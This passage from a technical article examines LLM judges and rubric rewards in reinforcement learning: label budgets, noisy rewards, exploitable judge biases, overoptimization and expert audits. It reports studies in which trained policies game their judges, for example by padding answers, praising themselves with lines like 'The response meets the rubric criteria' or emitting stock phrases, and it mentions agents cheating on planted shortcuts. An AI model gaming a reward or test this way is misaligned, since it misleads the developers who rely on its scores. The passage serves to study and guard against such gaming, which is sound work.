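For the medical answers, R² is only 0.385, although the judge agrees with the experts 82% of the time. To estimate a pass rate of about 60% to within 5 points, a developer would need 369 expert labels without the judge and about 230 with it. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, the developer would need about 650. Lee and colleagues give an example in which 200 labels and a judge with this sensitivity and specificity produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but the judge in that example passes 30% of the batch. It would pass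 the same share if every answer were bad, so the corrected estimate is zero, and much of the interval is cut off because a pass rate can't be negative.

A developer has to estimate R² from a pilot study, and will collect too few labels if the estimate is too high. R² can also vary between types of question. Kim describes 1,000 answers split into two equal groups, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, and a target of 200. The best plan uses 33 labels in the first group and 61 in the second, or 94 in all. Kim contrasts this with a poor plan that needs 195, but labelling the same share of both groups would take about 101. In Kim's other comparisons the best division saved at most 12.9%, so a random sample is a reasonable choice for anyone unsure of the R² in each group.

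Dorner and colleagues ask how much a judge could save at best. Using the best possible correction is like multiplying the number of expert labels by 1/(1 − R²). They prove that this factor is never more than 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. The proof has these premises:

1. The expert's label and the judge's verdict are both pass or fail.
2. The judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the answers, but on no larger a share than the experts pass.
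3. The correction is unbiased.
4. The experts label a random sample of the answers, and the correction uses only the labels and verdicts, without modelling the questions.

The second premise amounts to assuming that the judge is no better at the task than the model. This makes sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Suppose the experts pass 900 of 1,000 answers and the judge disagrees with them on 100. Even if the judge catches all 100 bad answers, it must also fail 100 good ones, so only half of the answers it fails are bad. R² is then 0.44, and the expert labels combined with the judge's scores give the same precision as 1.8 times as many expert labels alone. If the judge's errors include bad answers that it passed, it saves fewer labels.

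Accuracy above that level permits larger savings but doesn't guarantee them. The medical judge agrees with the experts on 82% of answers, and the experts pass only 60% of the policy's answers, so the limit doesn't apply, but the factor is still only 1.6. If the policy improved until the experts passed 90% of its answers, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the limit would apply and the factor would fall to 1.3. The judge in the earlier example would save almost no labels, even though it agreed with the experts on 90% of answers, because it missed all ten bad ones.

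Dorner and colleagues tested the limit with models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, the factor was often well below 2. It exceeded 2 only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and experts' preferences as the standard, the factor sometimes came close to 2 but never exceeded it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat, to slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than its judge. The limit is mathematical and doesn't depend on the generation of models.

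Developers can exceed the limit when its assumptions don't hold. For instance, if the judge makes half as many errors as the policy, the maximum factor rises from 2 to 4. A stronger judge or an expert's reference answer can provide that advantage. Shen and colleagues use bounds that accept some bias in exchange for a smaller average error. The proof doesn't cover reusing labels from an earlier batch, which Rogan–Gladen can do only if the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

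## What training does to a judge's errors

A calibration set measures how often the judge errs on the answers in that set. Training then shifts the model's answers toward whatever the judge rewards, so a judging error that was rare at the start can become common. As shown earlier, GRPO cancels a constant offset. This leaves the effects of random errors and of errors tied to a feature of the answer.

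### Random errors mostly slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what GRPO does with a pass-or-fail reward that contains random errors. In a large group, the average advantage of the good answers exceeds that of the bad ones by:

gap = J ÷ σ

J is Youden's J, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward scores in the group. If every group had the same proportions as the table of 200 medical answers, the judge would pass 66% of answers, so σ would be √(0.66 × 0.34) = 0.474 and the gap, J ÷ σ, would be 0.60 ÷ 0.474 = 1.27. A perfect judge would pass 60% and produce a gap of 2.04. The imperfect judge still pushes the policy in the right direction, but about 62% as hard.

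Training makes good answers more probable when J is positive and bad answers more probable when J is negative. When J is zero, the policy only drifts. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. With a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as it would with an error-free judge.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to write Python programs. Automated tests checked each program, and the researchers reversed some of the results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the problems set aside for evaluation. The table shows the share it solved after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

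| J | Wrong programs rewarded | Right programs not rewarded | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results follow the predicted order, and even a slightly negative J almost destroyed the model's ability. Every noisy run ended below the clean one. Since all the runs stopped at the same step, the experiment can't show whether the noisy ones would have caught up with more training.

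The two runs with a J of 0.3 ended 1.4 points apart, so rewarding wrong programs did more harm than failing right ones. The formula suggests that the difference comes from σ. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, a judge whose only errors are false failures passes very few programs, so σ is small and the gap is about 1.6. A judge whose only errors are false passes accepts about three quarters of the programs, so σ is larger and the gap is about 0.7.

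The conclusion that noise affects only speed also depends on leaving out GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference copy. Rad and colleagues switched this penalty off in their experiment. With the penalty, their equations settle at a point where the pull of the reward balances that of the reference copy. The smaller J is, the more bad answers remain at that point, however long training lasts.

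Experiments disagree about how much random error a policy can tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes one by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. A Qwen model still scored 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, but a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points in fixed-length runs that had a drift penalty but lacked the usual cap on each update. Even truly random errors can therefore do harm.

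### Errors a policy can learn to use

The formula assumes that the judge errs equally often on every kind of bad answer. Judge R meets this assumption for length, passing 30% of both long and short bad answers. Judge S has the same J of 0.60 but passes 60% of long bad answers and none of the short ones.

A bias like judge S's can reverse the direction of training. For example, 60% of the policy's short answers to a question might be good, but only 30% of its long ones, because the extra material introduces mistakes. Both judges pass 90% of good answers, whatever their length.

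| | Good answers | Judge R passes | Judge S passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 60% | 66% | 54% |
| Long answers | 30% | 48% | 69% |

Judge R rewards the policy for keeping its answers short, while Judge S rewards it for writing long ones. Under Judge S, the average reward score can therefore rise from 0.54 to 0.69 while the share of good answers halves. Judge S has a positive J for both short answers (0.90) and long ones (0.30), so a positive J for each kind of answer doesn't prevent this when the policy can move from one kind to the other.

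Such an error does this much damage only if the policy finds it. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false pass *exploitable* if the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. They adapt the idea from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, in which Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. The researchers knew every correct answer, so they could plant errors in the reward and measure true accuracy separately.

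| Error planted in the reward | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random reversals | Rose more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Failing right answers in one common format | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Passing answers that were nearly right | Stalled below the level reached with correct rewards |
| Passing any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalled |
| Passing any answer containing "python" | Fell almost to zero |

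Systematic false failures did little lasting harm here because the policy learned to avoid the format that triggered them. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy switched to Chinese when the reward failed correct answers written in English. Near misses did more harm because, by about step 50, the judge was passing nearly every wrong answer. The answers in a group then mostly had equal scores, which don't change the policy.

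The two trigger words had different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened politely and then did sound arithmetic, while one rewarded for "python" wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for correct rewards.

The judge's initial error rate did not predict the damage. Egashira and colleagues found that accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while accepting them on both sides caused only a stall, even though it allowed more errors. This is probably because a one-sided allowance rewards the policy for aiming away from the right answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extra reward the trigger brought, multiplied by how often the policy already used it, did predict the damage.

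Real judges have exploitable errors too. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to pass answers beginning with stock reasoning phrases. After a policy was trained with that judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on maths collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But a policy rewarded by programming tests that passed some wrong programs did not learn to write more of them in 800 steps.

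A mistake that the judge and the policy share is somewhere in between. Zhu and Kang, again according to Gupta and Joshi, trained models on answer keys that contained the models' own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five maths tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was wrong. This resembles the earlier case in which the judge and the policy make the same mistake about the bicarbonate dose. The policy already gives the answer that the judge wrongly rewards, so it doesn't have to discover it.

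Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a right answer, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a Qwen model. It is good evidence that the pattern of errors matters more than their number, but weaker evidence of how quickly a policy would find errors in a judge that scores medical advice.

### How soon a policy finds a bias

Wang and colleagues, who divide a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, built a test environment called CHERRL to measure what training does to a judge's errors. One judge scores each answer with an ordinary rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a particular feature. The researchers train the policy on the sum but can see both parts. They date the start of reward hacking to the step when the two scores have clearly separated and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers.

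Qwen3-4B was trained on health questions and on instruction-following tasks, with four planted preferences in each. Hacking began in six of the eight runs. An odds ratio above 1 in the table means that the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps.

| Planted preference | Task | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
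| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| A particular format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the policy learned to exploit a judge's preference for a feature sooner if that feature already correlated with good answers. There were only six runs, but a plausible explanation is that training reinforces the feature along with the good answers, so it is already spreading before the bonus has much effect. If that is right, a policy would exploit a judge's preference for length early wherever longer answers tend to be better. The preference would also be hard to spot in a calibration set, because the judge would seem to be rewarding quality.

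Once hacking began, most of the features spread quickly, but the format did not. Qwen3-4B produced the format only 66% of the time even when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A more capable policy might have exploited it faster.

The effect on quality depended on the planted bias. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The policy rewarded for particular words improved to 44.4, while the one rewarded for praising itself fell to 36.1. A bonus of 0.5 is probably larger than most real biases. In further runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the policy found the preferences in the same order, though hacking began earlier with a larger bonus.

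Self-praise also appears when nobody has deliberately rewarded it. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on answers that a stronger model had written with access to the rubric, then used reinforcement learning on science questions. After 600 steps, 75.2% of the trained model's answers contained phrases that mentioned the rubric or said the answer was correct. One answer got full marks for describing a derivation it didn't include and adding that "The response meets the rubric criteria."

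The researchers had the same judge grade the flagged answers again, this time with an instruction not to credit such claims. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Another policy had a different first stage, in which the stronger model guided it word by word through its own attempts. It made such claims in only 1.7% of answers, and its score hardly changed. The judge had the same weakness in both runs, but only the first policy learned to exploit it. The remedy took little work once someone had read the answers and noticed the problem.

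### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how a judge's errors grow during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They used a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as the reference standard. On the policy's answers before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

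Every 25 steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members marked as not met.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two thirds of the policy's apparent new gains. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points, so using a larger policy did not reduce the problem.

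The exploitation rate could rise even if the number of errors stayed the same, because it counts only new credits, and mistakes make up a larger share of these when a policy runs out of real improvements. HealthBench gives separate evidence that quality fell. With the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper's text gives the figure as a quarter). With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. The weak judge's own scores kept rising, so they didn't indicate when to stop training.

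The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake, with GPT-5.4 describing each case:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer implied or left out.
- In 29%, the answer was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea, but did not make the required point.

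The easily misjudged criterion in the acidosis rubric is compound, since it asks for both the calculation and the safer dose. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many. Developers could therefore reduce these errors with either judge by splitting compound criteria into separate ones, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

They also found a way to detect the peak without the panel. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and compared how probable those answers were under the policy with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more the policy has absorbed the rubric's criteria. In all four runs this measure closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. A developer can use it to decide when to stop training, but not to identify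 which errors the policy has learned, and it relies on the rubric describing a good answer.

All these results depend on the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its judgments with those of medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or not met. The panel members' macro-F1 was between 79 and 81, similar to experts' agreement with each other on similar tasks. The panel's unanimous rejections, which define the exploitation rate, matched the experts' judgments about as well.

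However, the answers in that check came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and the rubrics were different too. Neither model had been trained to get high scores from GPT-4o-mini. Training selected the policy's answers because they scored well with a judge, and answers that mislead one model may well mislead others. The check shows that the panel can apply a rubric to ordinary answers, but not how often it is right about the trained policy's answers. The researchers acknowledge that the check doesn't directly validate the panel on those answers.

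The same check casts doubt on the word "stronger". GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts as well as the panel members did, with a macro-F1 of 80 in both fields. When it credits a criterion that the panel rejects, the panel may be wrong, so part of the 15% to 28% exploitation rate may not be exploitation. The weak judge's macro-F1 was 76 in medicine and 75 in science, about 4 to 6 points lower. A developer who saw only those figures might reasonably have chosen the cheaper judge, and would not have expected training results to differ so much.

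### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

A policy can also raise its reward score without any error by the judge. If the rubric leaves out something important, the judge can apply every criterion correctly while the answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this in the medical run with the strong judge. The three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's on 500 questions, first with the rubric and then without it.

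With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. (A table in the paper that leaves out ties gives 86% and 82%.) The models also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
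| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Much of this pattern comes from the rubrics. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% went to avoiding errors or other faults. The contents of a good answer are easy to list, but nobody can list every false statement an answer might make. During training, the policy's answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and came to contain more incorrect claims.

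The comparison may exaggerate the decline. The models judging without a rubric had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark down an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong, which fairly describes the trained policy's answers. Recent judges also tend to penalize padding, as Lukassen and colleagues found. No physician compared the two sets of answers, so we don't know how many patients or doctors would have preferred the shorter ones.

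The gap was smaller on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics and gave about 22% of the weight to avoiding faults. The result is consistent with the idea that rubrics with more penalties allow less of this kind of hacking, but the policy had not trained on these rubrics, so it doesn't show what training on them would do.

Finding a gap in the rubric requires a different check from finding an error by the judge. If experts only mark each criterion as met or not met, they may agree with the judge on every one and have no way to report that the answer is too long or contains a false claim that no criterion mentions. To find a gap, they have to grade the answer as a whole, preferably before seeing the rubric.

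### When to stop training

The pattern of rising scores and falling quality appeared before rubrics were used in training. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied *overoptimization* in the reward models used in RLHF. As training against a reward model continued, the policy's score on a more trusted measure rose and then fell.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same curve with a general-purpose judge and a rubric. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to HealthBench questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. A constant difference in leniency between the judges can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. On science questions, the score Claude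 gave fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. All the answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is left out, while an answer that is better in many respects still scores well. The researchers offer this explanation as an intuition and don't claim to have proved it.

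The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy, with and without dropping half of the criteria.

| | Peak | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria made the decline smaller but did not prevent it. In science, the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. Dropping groups of similar criteria worked somewhat better, because otherwise a near-copy of a dropped criterion keeps rewarding the same shortcut. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers within a group differed most made the late scores worse than making no change.

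Stopping at the peak would have helped more than dropout did, because in both subjects the full-rubric policy was better at its peak than the dropout policy was later on. But the developer needs a measure other than the training judge to recognize the peak. Yang and colleagues used a judge that costs twenty times as much per token, which is affordable every 20 steps but not for every answer. Dropout is useful for a developer who can't measure quality often enough to stop in time. It probably does little about a bias that affects every criterion, such as marking any criterion as met when the answer is long, because that bias remains whichever criteria are left out. Each result comes from a single training run, and no experts graded the answers.

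### Why an early expert check expires

Training can make a judge less accurate even if the policy never learns to exploit it, because training removes the bad answers that the judge catches and leaves those it passes. Judge S always gives short bad answers a score of zero, so they soon become rare, while long bad answers often survive. If only the long ones remain, the judge's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.40, even though it scores each kind of answer as before.

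Better policies may also make mistakes that are harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge the answers without a key. As the model writing the answers became stronger, the judges' specificity fell substantially, while their sensitivity rose slightly. Gupta and Joshi report that specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17. Zhou, Xu and colleagues compared finished models of different ability and did not follow one policy through training, so their study makes a similar fall during training plausible but does not show how large it would be.

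Suppose the developer in the medical example had experts label the 200 answers before training, then trained the policy and had the judge score 10,000 new ones. It passes 84% of them, up from 66%. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the old sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.70 gives:

(0.84 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.90

The share of good answers seems to have risen from 60% to 90%. But if specificity has fallen to 0.30 and sensitivity hasn't changed, J is now only 0.20, and the correct figure is:

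(0.84 − 0.70) ÷ 0.20 = 0.70

The table shows what each case would mean for every 100 new answers.

| | Specificity still 0.70 | Specificity now 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 90 | 70 |
| Good answers that the judge passes | 81 | 63 |
| Bad answers that the judge passes | 3 | 21 |
| All answers that the judge passes | 84 | 84 |

In the second case the policy has improved by 10 points, not 30, and 25% of the answers that the judge passes are bad, up from 18% before training. If specificity had fallen a little further, to 0.25, the true rate would be 60%, the same as before training.

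The usual margin of error accounts for the small number of answers that the experts labelled, but not for changes in the judge's error rates after the labelling. The 95% interval calculated from the old labels runs from about 82% to 98% around the estimate of 90%, which excludes the true figure of 70%. Labelling 2,000 answers before training instead of 200 would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

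Only expert labels on the new answers can show which case is true, but a fairly small sample is enough. Experts would pass about 90 out of 100 randomly chosen answers in the first case and about 70 in the second.

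## What expert labels add to the reward, and where to spend them

Those 100 labels would show how much the policy had improved, but the judge would keep making the same mistakes. Expert labels can also change the reward itself. A developer can use a label in four ways, which address different problems.

| Use of the label | What it can repair | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the judge's prompt or rubric | A mistake that someone can put into words, such as a missing criterion | Preferences that nobody can state |
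| Replace the judge's label on chosen items | The judge's errors on those items | Answers the policy hasn't written yet |
| Train a reward model | Preferences that experts show in their choices but can't easily explain | Answers unlike those the experts labelled |
| Audit the policy's answers during training | Nothing directly, but it shows when to stop or repair the reward | Errors that the experts also miss |

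A training run like the one Gunjal and colleagues describe needs at least 28,800 reward scores. Replacing the judge's scores on 200 answers changes less than 1% of that total, and the policy may never write those exact answers again. Revising the rubric, by contrast, affects every later score. Replacing individual labels makes more sense when training reuses the same items, such as when a developer fits a reward model to a fixed set of pairs.

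### Rubrics fitted to expert work

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, repaired a rubric without collecting new labels. They removed one section, such as the introduction, from published computer science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements. The same two models then judged the replacements against the originals and preferred the model-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With rubrics from a standard prompt, the model-written sections scored higher than the originals every time.

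Those rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should contain. They rewarded sections that restated the whole paper and penalized human authors for leaving things out. The medical rubrics in the previous section had a similar fault.

To fix this, the researchers assumed that the published human section was always better than the model's. A language model repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics, trying to raise the human sections' scores relative to the model sections'. The process used only 52 sections from 13 papers. On held-out validation papers, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for model sections. The new rubrics rewarded economy and careful selection of content.

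The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on these rubrics, fitted a second set to the faults that remained, and trained on both. They kept a third set for testing. On a scale where the human sections score 10, the model rose from 8.1 to 11.3 on the first set but only from 8.4 to 9.6 on the third. Some of that difference is expected, because the third set targeted the faults that remained after training. But a developer who looked only at the first set would have concluded that the model wrote better than the experts.

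In a blind comparison on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained policy's sections to the original model's by 16 to 2. The result is encouraging, but the comparison was small and didn't test the policy against human authors. The method could also produce rubrics that detect human writing instead of good writing, since it treats every human text as better. The researchers told the revising model to look for genuine quality, but that doesn't guarantee it will.

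### The same labels in a prompt or a reward model

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) used one set of human labels in two ways. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 crowd workers on messages that AI agents had written for users. Workers saw two versions of a message, marked whether each leaked private information or omitted something the task needed, chose the better one and explained why. The workers weren't experts, but ordinary people's expectations are a reasonable standard for privacy.

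One reward came from a judge that compared the policy's new messages for a task. Its prompt included the annotations for that task's two reference messages as guidance. The other reward came from a reward model trained on the workers' preferences and leak labels. The table gives the share of messages that neither leaked nor omitted anything.

| Policy | Before training | Reward model | Annotations in the judge's prompt |
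|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The judge was a frozen copy of the model in training. Using it as the reward made the policy worse without the annotations, but with them it was the best reward in the study. The annotations for a task also applied to every new message for that task, which makes good use of each label, but people have to annotate every task used in training.

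The comparison isn't entirely fair to the reward model. It wasn't trained on the workers' explanations or on their omission labels, which were too rare to learn from. The policies trained with it then omitted needed information in about 60% of messages. The judges that produced the final scores also had human annotations in their prompts, which may have favoured the policies whose training used annotations in the same way.

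### Learning from experts' edits

Edits can teach a reward model things that experts find hard to explain. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and expert writers then improved. Each original is paired with its improved version, with quality scores from 1 to 10. The researchers trained a small model on 1,000 of the pairs and tested it on five sets of writing comparisons.

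The reward model chose the preferred text 74.3% of the time on average, compared with 64.3% for o3 and 40.9% for GPT-4o, which did worse than guessing. But some of the reward model's accuracy may come from recognizing AI writing. It was right on 99.8% of pairs in one set that compared human and AI text, and a commercial AI detector, which doesn't assess quality, averaged 65.0% over the five sets. When people wrote both texts, the reward model was right 67.3% of the time, about the same as o1.

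The researchers then checked the reward model again with nine professional writers. Language models wrote 100 drafts and edited each one 20 times. The writers ranked the draft, a random edit and the edit with the highest reward score. When comparing two texts, their preference matched the reward scores 66% of the time. Agreement rose with the gap between the scores, from 55% for gaps of half a point or less to 72.2% for gaps above one point and 80% for gaps above three.

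The reward model is therefore useful for picking the best of several edits, because a person can ignore small differences in score. But GRPO would give slight differences within a closely scored group as much weight as large differences in other groups, even though this reward model is barely better than random at ranking such close edits. A developer training on these scores could treat small differences as ties. Chakrabarty and colleagues used the scores only to select edits, so nobody has tested this.

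### Sending only some items to people

If people can label only a few items, the developer has to guess where the judge is wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, make this guess with a reward model:

1. GPT-4o chooses the better answer in every pair, and a reward model learns from its choices.
2. The researchers rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o. Strong agreement suggests that the label is right.
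3. They reverse the labels with which the reward model disagrees most strongly, without asking anyone.
4. People label a batch of the next most doubtful pairs.
5. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated several times, and from the labels that seem reliable. The cycle then repeats.

On 161,000 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries of Reddit posts, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Labelling the same number of pairs chosen at random helped much less. We should expect this, because if GPT-4o is wrong about a quarter of the pairs, labelling a random 6% corrects only 1.5% of the labels. Repeating the cycle without human labels hardly helped.

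The saving is probably smaller in practice. The study's "human" labels came from existing datasets, not from new annotation. The researchers had also reversed 25% of the labels in the first dataset and 20% in the second, wherever a reward model trained on the full dataset disagreed with them, and they treated the result as the truth. This gives an advantage to a method that uses a reward model to find errors, because another reward model helped decide which labels were correct.

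In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a reward model's known mistakes to find more items worth labelling. For each human-verified pair that the reward model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs. Language models labelled these, with human-verified examples in the prompt. After eight rounds, they had about a million pairs. They then continued without human annotators and kept 26 million of 40 million pairs. At the time, their best reward model led the open models on seven benchmarks.

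They also tested parts of the method on the first round. Filtering the data with human labels raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering with language models alone. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, while labels from those who also had guidelines, search engines and other tools added 3.2. A developer with little expert time should probably prefer fewer labels made with care.

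### Why the audit needs its own labels

Once a developer has used labels to improve the reward, the judge's agreement with those labels no longer shows how accurate it will be on other answers. Suppose the developer tries 20 prompts on the 200 medical answers, and the judge is right 82% of the time with each one. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best-scoring prompt will match about 87% of the labels, and the extra 5 points will be luck. Real prompts share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but choosing the highest score always selects partly for luck. If the developer replaces the judge's labels with the experts' labels, agreement on those items is perfect by definition.

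Tamber and colleagues avoided part of this problem by labelling 30 test items themselves. On leaks, four judges' average kappa with these labels was 0.45 without annotations, 0.54 when the judges saw the crowd's annotations of the other message in the pair, and 0.59 when they also saw the annotations of the message they were judging. The researchers consider 0.54 more realistic than 0.59, since a policy's new messages have no annotations.

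After recording an audit's result, a developer can reuse its labels to revise the rubric or train a reward model, but the next audit will then need new labels.

An audit also has to include the policy's own answers. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained language models with different reward models and had Chatbot Arena users vote on the trained models' answers. Among the top reward models, higher scores on the standard benchmark of the time correlated with worse performance by the trained language models.

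### Which answers to audit

Suppose the developer can pay experts to label 100 answers, and the judge is wrong about 18% of all answers, as in the table of 200. A random sample will contain about 18 errors, giving an estimated error rate of 18%, plus or minus 7.5 points. Random sampling works less well for rare features because the sample contains few examples of them. For example, the developer may suspect that the judge favors answers that claim to follow official guidelines. If 5% of answers make this claim, the sample will include only about five of them.

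A stratified sample takes a fixed number from each group, for example 50 answers with the claim and 50 without. Suppose the judge is wrong about 28 of the first group and 8 of the second. That is strong evidence of a bias, and the developer can still estimate the overall error rate by weighting the groups by their real sizes:

0.05 × 0.56 + 0.95 × 0.16 = 0.18

The margin grows to about 10 points, a modest increase in exchange for learning about the bias. Without the weights, the error rate would appear to be 36%.

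The third option is to label answers on which two judges disagree. Suppose a second judge is also wrong about 18% of answers, and both are wrong about the same 10%. They then disagree on 16% of answers, and the first judge is wrong in half of those cases.

| Sample of 100 | First judge's errors found | Overall error rate | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18 | 18% ± 7.5 points | Errors tied to rare features |
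| Stratified by a suspected bias | 36 | 18% ± 10 points, after weighting | Biases that nobody suspected |
| Disagreements between judges | 50 | No estimate | Errors that both judges make |

Reviewing the cases where the judges disagree is the quickest way to find errors, but it misses every error the judges share, and here those make up more than half of the first judge's errors.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), for example, gave AI agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the visible score but fails on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether the agent had cheated in each of 1,258 runs, and they agreed on 93.6%. People then labelled 31 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. The researchers chose these runs to focus on difficult cases, especially those where the judges disagreed.

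After the researchers excluded unclear verdicts, each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases. When the two judges agreed, they matched it in 18 of 23. The other five cases are valuable because comparing the judges could not have revealed these errors, but they are weak evidence of how common such errors are. Applying the same 22% error rate to all 1,177 runs on which the judges agreed would give about 256 shared errors, whereas the labels show only that there were at least five, if the human labels are correct. Prasad and colleagues therefore call the exercise a targeted audit, not an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

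A sensible audit combines a random sample for estimating error rates with a smaller, targeted sample for looking for new problems. The developer should keep the two samples separate when calculating error rates.

### A schedule for the medical policy

Suppose the medical policy trains for 300 steps. The developer could spend the experts' time like this:

| When | What the experts judge | Purpose |
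|---|---|---|
| Before training | The 200 answers already labelled | Measure the judge, then revise its rubric |
| Before training | 100 fresh answers | Test the revised judge |
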